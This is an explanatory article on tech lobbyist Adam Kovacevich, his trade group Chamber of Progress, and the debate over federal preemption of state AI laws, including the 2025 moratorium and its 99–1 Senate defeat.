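# Adam Kovacevich's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

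## Who Adam Kovacevich is and what preemption means

Adam Kovacevich is an American technology lobbyist and former Democratic aide. He founded Chamber of Progress, a trade group that is funded by technology companies and calls itself center-left. The technology industry is one side in a long dispute over who should regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted in October 2026, and the states have written their own. Under federal preemption, federal law would override some or all of those state laws. Supporters want one national rule to replace what they call a patchwork of differing state laws. Preemption can take several quite different forms, some of which would leave far more state law in force than others.

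### From press secretary to trade group founder

Kovacevich began his career in the moderate wing of the Democratic Party. According to *About Adam*, on his website, he was spokesman for Cal Dooley, a California congressman who helped found the centrist New Democrat Coalition, and for Senator Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, in the Senate and during Lieberman's 2004 presidential campaign. He was also communications director of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, before he joined Google in January 2007.

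At Google he eventually led a 15-person team responsible for US policy strategy and external affairs. The team campaigned on privacy, antitrust, copyright, taxes and the liability of online platforms for what their users post. He lists among his projects an effort to end the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's search and advertising practices, and creating new advocacy organizations on subjects such as copyright. He left in 2019 and then ran government relations in North America and Asia Pacific for Lime, a scooter rental company that has to negotiate its rules city by city.

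Kovacevich incorporated Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and announced it on March 29, 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) described a group that would advocate policies the industry supports as regulatory scrutiny grew. The group has since lobbied in state capitals and in Washington. Kovacevich's biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal network, includes a New York Times description of the group as "one of the most powerful tech lobby groups". People usually supply their own biographies to the society, so Kovacevich probably chose the quotation. Chamber of Progress has no connection with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

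### Who funds the group, and whether that matters

Chamber of Progress's first partner companies included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Zillow and the self-driving car company Waymo. The list has since changed, and AI companies are now prominent on it. In June 2024 The Hollywood Reporter named Amazon, Apple and Meta as members, in an article excerpted by the copyright blogger Currier. The article covered the group's "Generate and Create" campaign, which defends the legality of training AI systems on copyrighted works. Another press report on Currier's blog named the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, as current funders. It listed Meta, Google and the image generator Midjourney, all facing copyright suits, as past or current backers. Chamber of Progress does not disclose how much each company gives.

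Critics have attacked the group on this ground from the beginning. *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan* (Mother Jones, April 2021) described its apparent strategy as backing key parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation of technology. In *Silicon Valley’s Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog on corporate influence in government, accused Kovacevich of putting a "progressive facade" on a business lobby whose goal was "turning Silicon Valley’s policy preferences into the Democratic platform". It cited as evidence his years at Google, his donation to the Republican congressman Jim Jordan and his friendship with the Republican senator Tom Cotton. It also said it could not verify a line in his biography calling him "a significant voice in the progressive movement", a description that the Federalist Society's version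 of the biography credits to Washingtonian magazine.

The group's standing answer is that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions" and that it keeps to its stated principles even when those partners disagree, according to the *Chamber of Progress* profile at the National Law Review. Kovacevich made much the same point at the launch, when he told MediaPost that the companies had no seats on the board and no vote on the group's work (*Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*).

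Both accounts could be accurate. Funders without a vote can still stop paying, so a group that depends on their money has reason to avoid driving them away. Companies can also pick a founder whose views they already like, and then they don't need to give instructions. The group's record doesn't settle the matter. It opposed efforts in California to reclassify some rideshare and delivery drivers as employees, which suited Uber and DoorDash. It also supported higher corporate taxes in 2021, apparently against the financial interests of the companies behind it. A sympathetic reader will see the tax position as proof of independence, while Mother Jones would presumably see it as something the group had to do to be accepted in Democratic politics.

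The dispute over funding should affect how much a reader trusts claims that are hard to check. If a trade group surveys its own members and reports that state laws will cost them a certain sum, its interest in a large number is a good reason to wait for someone else's estimate. That interest is also a reason to ask which laws the group left out of its examples. But if a lobbyist points out that Colorado and California define an automated decision differently, anyone can check the claim by reading the two laws. The dispute also can't settle whether Congress or a state legislature should set the rules for AI, because that depends partly on values, and a bad motive on one side doesn't make the other side's values right.

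### What preemption does

Preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law and requires state judges to follow it. For example, Congress has set a national minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and a state cannot let an employer covered by that law pay less. But Congress left states free to require more, and many do.

Congress can displace state law expressly, with a clause that lists what states may no longer regulate. Even without such a clause, courts find preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or when federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state ones. Preemption of either kind requires a federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI, which is why much of the dispute is about what Congress should enact.

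Whether anyone besides Congress can preempt state AI laws is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is hard to dispute for a president acting alone, because an executive order with no statute behind it does not override state law. Agencies are more complicated, because courts allow federal regulations to preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given the agency.

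The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more than $7.25 but not less. If it were also a ceiling, no state could require more. Under a federal floor, a company that operates nationally may still face fifty sets of rules, each stricter than the federal one in its own way, while a ceiling would leave it with one set on the subjects it covers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was arguing for a single rulebook in November 2026 while Congress weighed a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA is a separate trade group from Chamber of Progress, so its position isn't evidence of Kovacevich's.

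A federal ceiling on state AI laws can be narrow or temporary. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a June 2026 draft bill that combined a federal framework with a three-year preemption of state laws related to AI development. A state law about how landlords or employers use AI might well survive such a clause, depending on how courts read "development".

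A moratorium bans states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, and it need not come with any federal rules. The wage equivalent would be Congress suspending every state's minimum wage without setting a federal one. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have lasted ten years, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of a ceiling and supporters of a moratorium can both say they want to end the patchwork of state laws, but only a ceiling replaces it with a federal rule.

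Court rulings against individual state laws differ from preemption, although news coverage often conflates the two. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing its 2024 AI act. That order applied only to Colorado. The legal ground for such a ruling may have nothing to do with federal AI policy. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on software that generates fake nude images, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, but a win would remove only Minnesota's ban and would not by itself create a national rule on fake nudes.

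Most preemption proposals also have to deal with generally applicable law, meaning law that covers AI without being written for it. Fraud is illegal whether or not a chatbot carries it out, and an employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law even if software did the sorting. Proposals would often leave such laws in place, but it is sometimes hard to tell them apart from AI laws. Illinois put its rules on AI in employment, in effect since January 2026, into its existing Human Rights Act, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. The result could be called an AI law or an ordinary civil rights law, and whether it survived preemption might depend on the classification.

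### The state laws at stake

After governors vetoed or derailed several broad AI bills, state legislators returned with narrower ones, according to Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. These bills dealt with how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

The laws on catastrophic risk apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires the largest of them to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and AI Law Tracker lists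 its effective date as January 1, 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the best-known state attempt to make companies guard against discrimination by AI systems, but it never took effect. Legislators replaced it in May 2026, two weeks after the court order and about seven weeks before its June 30 start date. The replacement, SB 26-189, went from introduction to the governor's signature in thirteen days and passed with very few votes against it. It covers technology that helps make "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out duties for two kinds of company. A developer, which builds the system, must document its intended uses, training data and known limitations. A deployer, which uses the system on people, must tell them so. After an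 adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

These duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's pending lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because of the suit, which xAI had filed against the earlier act. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general that month to revisit the draft of the detailed rules. They objected to the short compliance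 period and to possible conflicts with existing laws.

California's own rules on automated decisions, which its privacy regulator wrote under the state's consumer privacy act, start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the two regimes in *A view from DC*. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applicants and a loan officer makes the final decision. Colorado's law covers the software if the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's rules apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgment, so they would not cover this bank if the officer knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with the other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise. California also exempts many smaller companies, while Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. But California goes further on remedies, since in many cases a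 business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

The remaining laws mostly target particular harms. Minnesota's ban on fake nude images took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Connecticut's AI law, which began to take effect in October 2026, requires employers to disclose in their mandatory mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. Some of these laws are harder than others for a national company to follow. Training a separate frontier model for each state would be impractical, but an employer can add a line to a Connecticut layoff notice without changing what it does in Ohio.

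## The argument that differing state AI laws need one federal rule

### What Kovacevich's group has asked for

The best record of how Kovacevich's group approaches state AI laws is its letters to officials in California, Colorado, New York and Maryland. The group opposes a particular bill or law in each letter and does not ask Congress to override state law in any of them.

In a March 2024 letter, Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic risks. The group argued that the state should pursue people who misuse AI, that developers could not realistically certify a model as safe before training it, and that the bill would favor existing models over new ones. That August, in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, the group and several others asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he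 did.

In May 2024 Chamber of Progress asked Governor Jared Polis to veto Colorado's AI act and instead strengthen the state's existing laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay. After Polis signed the act, the group wrote to a state task force, asking it to delay the act and replace its broad duties with rules for particular sectors. (The letter is dated December 2025, but its contents suggest it was written in 2024.) In March 2025 the group gave Maryland much the same advice about a similar bill, objecting that annual assessments would be expensive and that the bill's definition of AI would cover most consumer software. Even if every state strengthened its own civil rights laws, a national employer would still have to follow many different laws rather than one national rule.

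Two of the letters come closer to the argument for preemption. In May 2025 Chamber of Progress was the first signatory of a letter against New York's RAISE Act, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories objected that the bill would reach developers anywhere in the country, which would make New York "a de facto national regulator" and could create conflicts with other state or federal rules. But they recommended enforcing existing laws and writing narrow rules against misuse, and did not ask for a federal statute.

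In March 2026, Chamber of Progress told Maryland legislators that a chatbot bill would add a second set of privacy rules to those in the state's new privacy law, with different definitions of consent and profiling. The group said companies that had just adapted to the privacy law would need another compliance system for one kind of product. This is the patchwork argument applied within a single state. The group proposed aligning the bill with the privacy law.

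Kovacevich discussed the proposed moratorium in June 2025, in ABC News' *House Republicans propose 10-year ban on state AI regulations in budget bill*. ABC described the topic as the effect of having no federal AI regulation, a concern that people on both sides of the moratorium raised. It isn't clear from the letters whether he favors preemption, so the full argument has to come from people who have made it openly. They include Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the business groups TechNet, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. CCIA's Matt Schruers leads the industry's side of the fight, according to Broadband Breakfast.

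### The argument in five steps

Their argument has roughly this form:

1. State AI laws differ in ways that matter to the companies that must follow them.
2. Following many different laws costs more than following one, and small companies suffer most.
3. Companies tend to apply the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California or New York in effect sets rules for the whole country.
4. Congress is a better judge than any state of what a national market needs.
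5. Therefore federal law should displace state AI laws.

The claims about differences, costs and large states are factual. Anyone can check them by comparing the laws, measuring what companies spend and finding out whether they follow one state's rules everywhere. The claim about Congress is partly factual, but it also depends on how much a person values local control.

Even if the three factual claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They describe a problem with state laws but don't show that a federal law would be better, or that fixing the problem requires displacing state laws rather than something milder. The claims about cost and about large states are also in some tension. A company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere has only one set of rules to follow, so its costs depend on how strict those rules are. Both claims can be true of different laws, but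 then supporters need to say which laws they mean.

### How much state laws differ

Supporters of preemption often say that state AI laws conflict. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* asked supporters of the moratorium to name state rules that required companies to do mutually exclusive things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Obsolete replied that inconsistency is not the same as contradiction, and Chilson did not name any rules that a company couldn't follow at the same time.

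If one state requires a notice within 10 days and another within 30, a company can satisfy both by sending it within 10. It could not comply with both if one state required it to keep a record that the other required it to delete. Colorado's 2024 act required employers to keep hiring data so that they could prove they had not discriminated, while California's privacy law lets people demand that companies delete their data. These rules seem to conflict, but California's law has an exception for data that a company must keep under another legal obligation, as Obsolete pointed out. Colorado has since replaced the 2024 act.

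Differences between state definitions can burden companies even when the laws don't contradict each other. A definition determines whether a law covers a product, so a company may need to check the same product separately in every state where it sells. It also has to find the exception in California's law and be confident that it applies. The count of 57 definitions doesn't measure this burden, however, because "legislation" can include bills that never passed, and two definitions with different wording may cover the same products.

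Counting laws gives a better idea of the scale than counting bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, spoke of fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. Hayden (2026) responded in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, with two counts of laws that had passed. In the first, the legislative tracking service MultiState.ai found that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, or 12 percent. Only 26 of the 136 directly regulated AI companies.

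For the second count, Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that 33 of them, from 12 states, regulated developers, deployers or both. This is also 12 percent, but of enacted laws, and it includes rules for businesses that only use AI. Many of the other laws would have little effect on a software company, such as budget items for university programs, task forces on government use of AI, and updates to child pornography statutes.

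These numbers undercut the claim about 1,200 bills, since a company doesn't have to comply with a bill that failed. They are weaker evidence that the patchwork is unimportant, because one broad law such as Colorado's can cost more to follow than dozens of narrow ones, and both counts stop before the laws of 2026. If the two counts used the same test for whether a law regulates companies, about four-fifths of those laws passed in 2025 alone, which would suggest a small but fast-growing body of law.

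Hayden also sees a growing consensus in the laws, because states share concerns about transparency, safety and children. But states that share a concern can still write rules that require separate paperwork. Hayden acknowledges that the laws' definitions differ and accepts that narrowly written federal preemption could be useful.

### What the differences cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is unrelated to Kovacevich's group, has published some of the most prominent cost figures. Jordan Crenshaw, who writes for it, put the losses from Colorado's 2024 act at 40,000 jobs and $7 billion. The figures come from Young and McKennie (2025), *The Economic Impact of Colorado's AI Policy*, a study for the Common Sense Institute, a research group in Colorado. The Chamber also ran its own analysis of the cost of imposing comprehensive AI rules nationwide.

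Neither study measures the cost of differences between states. The Colorado study examined how one state's law would affect companies that build or use AI. The Chamber's analysis assumed strict rules throughout the country, which is close to what a strict federal law would do. If the numbers are right, they are a reason to avoid rules like Colorado's at any level of government, including the federal level.

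The Colorado study also mostly left out effects on consumers, according to the Common Sense Institute, although it expected residents to bear costs too. Any estimate of how much the law would have helped people by preventing unfair rejections for jobs or loans would have to come from another study. Nobody can compare the forecast with actual results, because Colorado repealed the act before it took effect.

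An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A company with 20 employees sells hiring software in ten states. Each state requires its own notice to job applicants, and the ten notices cost $5,000 each to prepare, or $50,000 in total. One of the states also requires a yearly bias audit that costs $60,000. Because the company sells the same software everywhere, it needs only one audit and pays $110,000 in all.

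Suppose Congress replaces the ten notices with one national notice and keeps the audit. The company pays $65,000, and the $45,000 it saves comes entirely from having one rule. If Congress also drops the audit, the company pays only $5,000, but the extra $60,000 in savings comes from having a weaker rule. Attributing the full $105,000 to uniformity would overstate its savings by more than a factor of two. If the other nine states instead required the same audit, the company would pay nothing more, even though there would be more state laws.

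CCIA comes closer to the right question by describing the cost of building 50 compliance programs, or of separating teams that work under different states' rules. It argues that government contractors pass this cost on to federal agencies. But part of its savings estimate depends on the assumption that uniform rules would lead more workers to use AI. The figure of 50 also looks high for now, because Hayden found rules for developers or deployers in only 12 states through 2025.

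The claim about small companies is plausible because legal advice is largely a fixed cost. A lawyer who reads ten statutes charges about the same whether the client has 20 employees or 20,000. In a June 2025 letter supporting the moratorium, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that 25 percent of small business owners avoided AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns, and that a majority worried about the expense of following laws in other states. But the legal concerns could involve copyright or federal privacy rules, and the second figure measures how many owners worry about future expense, not how large that expense would be. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California did for many of them in its rules on automated decisions.

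In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) agrees that preemption would in principle simplify compliance, but objects that it would also eliminate protections ranging from children's safety laws to limits on how governments use AI. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, sees no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation. That is a fair point, but most of the broad laws are too new to have produced such evidence.

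### Whether large states set the rules for everyone

Thierer told a House hearing that some states are far more aggressive than others and have more influence on national markets, and that California and New York therefore set the baseline for everyone. Crenshaw likewise wrote that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". California's law does not legally govern a loan in Ohio, so the claim must be about what companies find practical.

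That depends on the product. A safety requirement in California is likely to affect the frontier model that people in Ohio use, while notices and appeals are easier to confine to one state. It also isn't always clear which state is strictest. Colorado's law on automated decisions covers more cases than California's rules, but California gives people stronger remedies, so a company that wanted one nationwide process would have to combine the two.

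The Fortune (2026) commentary on a federal AI framework welcomes the influence of leading states. It argues that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because state rules increasingly function as national standards. This responds to the complaint that state laws differ, but it largely concedes the complaint that large states set rules for the rest of the country. A voter in Ohio has no say over California's legislature, even when its rules benefit that voter.

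Some supporters of preemption object to state AI laws on partisan grounds. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier, 2025) recounts Vice President JD Vance's argument that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. But Hayden found a few Republican-led states among those that regulate AI companies. Texas, for example, prohibits AI systems from encouraging self-harm or crime.

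### Whether Congress is the better judge

Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, argues that Congress should make the rules because state officials don't know enough about AI or national security to set safety standards for frontier models. O'Bagy would leave evaluations and standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only the federal government could require audits and impact assessments.

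This argument is most persuasive on national security, where federal officials can see classified intelligence that state legislators can't. It is less persuasive for a law on how landlords screen tenants, since states have long regulated housing. States can also borrow expertise. Some of the laws Hayden surveyed require developers to publish how they plan to follow international standards, so legislators don't have to write technical standards themselves.

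Thierer also points to Congress's responsibility for interstate commerce. A reply in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, predicted years of lawsuits over whether the commerce power justified the 2025 moratorium. Congress probably has the power to regulate most commercial AI, but that doesn't show that it would pass a good rule, or that it would pass one at all.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, has raised the second possibility. He told Obsolete that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law also warned of a patchwork, and that six years later Congress had still not passed a national privacy law. He added that some of the companies that tell states to wait for Congress also work to stop Congress from acting. Schneier similarly objects that preemption would let companies lobby in Washington while state representatives lost the power to respond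 to their voters.

Supporters can answer that states will keep filling the gap as long as Congress lets them, and that a bill combining preemption with federal protections would close it. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government op-ed supporting the proposed Great American AI Act, makes this case and argues that people's protection should not depend on their zip code. Even Polis, who signed Colorado's act, has said he would prefer a federal framework.

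Weinberg replies that AI is too big and fast-moving for any single legislature, however competent. Several legislatures working at once will address more issues and try more ideas. This helps while nobody knows which rules work, but companies have to pay to comply with the different laws. The benefit is also smaller if states don't study the results or copy what succeeds.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

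The R Street Institute cites railroads, aviation and the internet as technologies on which Congress limited state regulation, and Obsolete adds trucking in 1994 and food labels in 1990. These examples show that preemption is a normal tool and that Congress can use it selectively. The trucking law stopped states from regulating prices, routes and services but left them authority over safety. The food labeling law created national nutrition labels and still allowed states to require some safety warnings.

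In both cases Congress removed differences that made it harder to move goods between states. Trucks would be delayed if they had to switch operating rules at each border, and food companies prefer not to print a separate label for each state. The closest parallel in AI is probably the frontier model, which a company trains once and offers everywhere. Laws on layoffs or tenant screening are more like the trucking safety rules, because companies can follow them state by state.

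The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, examined how the federal government and the states had divided authority over earlier technologies. It judged that preempting state AI laws across the board is "likely unnecessary for now". It recommended some early federal steps instead, with national security risks as an obvious place to begin. It named transparency rules as another candidate, but thought state experiments with them might be useful for a while. It also suggested revisiting the division of authority over time.

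This supports the claim about large states for a limited class of AI laws, and the claim about Congress mainly where the federal government knows something that states don't. Supporters of broader preemption could object that AI is developing faster than earlier technologies did, so Congress can't wait for decades of state experience. Carnegie instead argues that because AI is new, policymakers should try several approaches before permanently dividing responsibilities.

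### Ways to reduce the differences without displacing state law

Congress could also respond to differing state AI laws without overriding them. In a Georgetown law article, Hung (2026) proposes federal baselines, waivers for states that want to depart from a federal rule, and incentives for states to adopt model laws.

A federal baseline would let states set stricter rules, so on its own it would do little for companies that object to differing state laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, uses the Clean Air Act as an example of a federal floor, but that law also limits how much state rules can vary. Only California can seek a waiver to set its own emissions standards for new cars, and other states may adopt California's standards but can't write their own. Carmakers therefore have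 at most two sets of standards to meet. A similar AI law would allow a stricter alternative to the federal rule, although Congress would have to decide which state could write it.

Model laws would leave the choice with the states. Nearly every state has adopted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business transactions, so a company can sell goods across the country under broadly similar rules without a federal statute. But adoption took years, and legislatures often change a model before they pass it. The hypothetical hiring software company would save most of its $45,000 if its ten states adopted the same notice, but would lose part of those savings each time a state changed the wording.

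## The 2025 moratorium and the Senate's 99–1 vote against it

### What Kovacevich and his group said about the moratorium

There is no known statement by Kovacevich or Chamber of Progress for or against the moratorium from May to July 2025, when Congress was considering it. The description of Kovacevich's June 3 interview on ABC News doesn't show which side he took. He and the group may still have taken a position, since trade groups do much of their lobbying in private.

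The closest statement on record came in August 2025, after the vote, when Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* quoted Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state government relations: "Lawmakers should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state". Marshall was criticizing state AI rules, which does not necessarily mean wanting Congress to ban them.

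Chamber of Progress's position can't be reliably inferred from those of its members. The group says they have no vote on it, and early in 2025 they were asking for different things. According to Obsolete, in comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google asked for preemption together with a national framework for frontier models, while Amazon complained of a patchwork of state laws but didn't explicitly ask for preemption. A lobbyist working for both companies later pushed for the moratorium, but that is evidence of the companies' positions rather than the group's.

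### What the House text would have barred

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in a May 2024 blog post, which appears to be the origin of the idea, according to Obsolete. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year version into their budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

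The proposed moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but the ban on enforcement covered both new and existing ones. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, reprints the full text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

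The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any hardware, tool or data system that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. An ordinary credit score would fit that definition, although lenders used credit scores long before AI became a policy concern.

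The bill still let states enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties and laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. States could also impose requirements through a generally applicable law, as long as it treated AI the same as other systems that did a comparable job. For example, a rule requiring every lender to explain why it had rejected an applicant would probably have qualified, while a rule that covered only lenders using AI would not.

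The drafting made even this uncertain. The bill put the test for laws that promote AI and the test for generally applicable laws in a single exception, joined by "and". Read literally, the bill required a law to pass both tests, and no fraud statute has the promotion of AI as its main purpose. IAPP's *Policy analysis US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, from an association of privacy professionals, described them as separate exemptions, which is probably what the drafters intended. A court might also have decided that a fraud statute doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exemption. Courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that clear. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* expected that presumption to favor a narrow reading of the moratorium if judges found the text ambiguous.

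Others feared that the moratorium would be read much more broadly. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* argued that anyone could escape liability for almost any non-criminal act by adding technology to their work. Supporters replied in R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that civil rights law, product defect law and rules against deceptive practices would all remain in force. They did want to stop new state rules on automated decisions, which they considered an indirect way of regulating AI.

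Some state laws would have been hard to classify on either view. Tennessee's ELVIS Act prohibits copying an artist's voice by any technological means, so its text is not limited to AI. But legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reports in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that experts agree very little about what "generally applicable" means in this context and that past cases do little to clarify it. It expects different courts to reach different answers if Congress enacts such an exception. Companies that wanted a single predictable rule could have spent years waiting for those rulings.

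### How the moratorium became a condition on broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, too few to overcome a filibuster, so they used reconciliation. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that isn't really about the budget, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, judges whether a provision complies with the rule.

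The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI. That money had little to do with state law, and many people expected the Senate parliamentarian to reject the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million in new funding for BEAD, the federal broadband program. States that accepted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

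The parliamentarian approved this version on June 21, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides, but reopened the question five days later because of how much money was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the condition most likely applied to all $42.45 billion of BEAD funding, most of it unrelated to the new grants. According to Obsolete, senators then revised the text so that a state would risk its share of the older money only if it took some of the new money. Arnold and Bullock still considered the problem relevant to the June 30 text.

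Even on the milder reading, the offer was strange. To get an average of roughly $10 million in new money, a state would have put at risk its share of the existing program, which averaged around $800 million.

Arnold and Bullock also noticed that the text flatly prohibited participating states from enforcing their AI laws. Courts have allowed companies to sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so an AI company could probably have asked a federal judge to block a state's law even if the Commerce Department did not want to withhold any money. Arnold and Bullock thought this broke the Byrd Rule too, since lawsuits by outsiders are not a necessary condition of a grant.

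The BEAD condition also undermined the main argument for the moratorium. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's, according to Obsolete. New York could easily have turned down the new grants and kept its AI laws. Poorer and more rural states, which were less likely to regulate AI, had the most reason to accept. If California and New York had declined, companies would still have faced the laws of the two states that the moratorium's supporters complained about most.

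### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and state laws against child sexual abuse material. On June 29 she and Cruz released a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It listed laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's rights in their name, voice and likeness as examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep.

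But the listed laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that this test would probably defeat the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. Cruz and Blackburn might have replied that the test was meant to apply only to the last item on the list, common law (the law judges develop through their rulings). Arnold and Bullock thought the comma between the list and the test suggested that the test applied to every item. They added that the new test could endanger laws the previous draft had spared, such as data protection and facial recognition laws that burden AI more than other technology.

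More than 130 advocacy groups made a similar objection in a letter to Senate leaders. TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* described the signatories as mostly left-leaning and reported criticism of the compromise from both parties. Blackburn had abandoned the compromise by the end of June 30. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress (2025), she said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. She therefore openly favored preemption as part of federal legislation, and objected to the moratorium because it would come first.

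### The objection that nothing would replace the state laws

Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would nullify state laws on deceptive deepfakes, AI-generated explicit material, discriminatory rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. They may have overstated part of the loss, since the House text exempted criminal provisions and ordinary fraud law would probably still have covered many scams. Rent-setting algorithms are a stronger example. The moratorium would have suspended a civil law written specifically for them, because such a law directly regulates an automated decision system. Congress was offering tenants no replacement.

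Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same objection in a New York Times op-ed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the main passage, where he called the measure "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year wait was dangerous. Without a federal plan, he wrote, there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Amodei sympathized with the wish for simpler rules, so his objection would be much weaker against a bill that included a serious federal standard.

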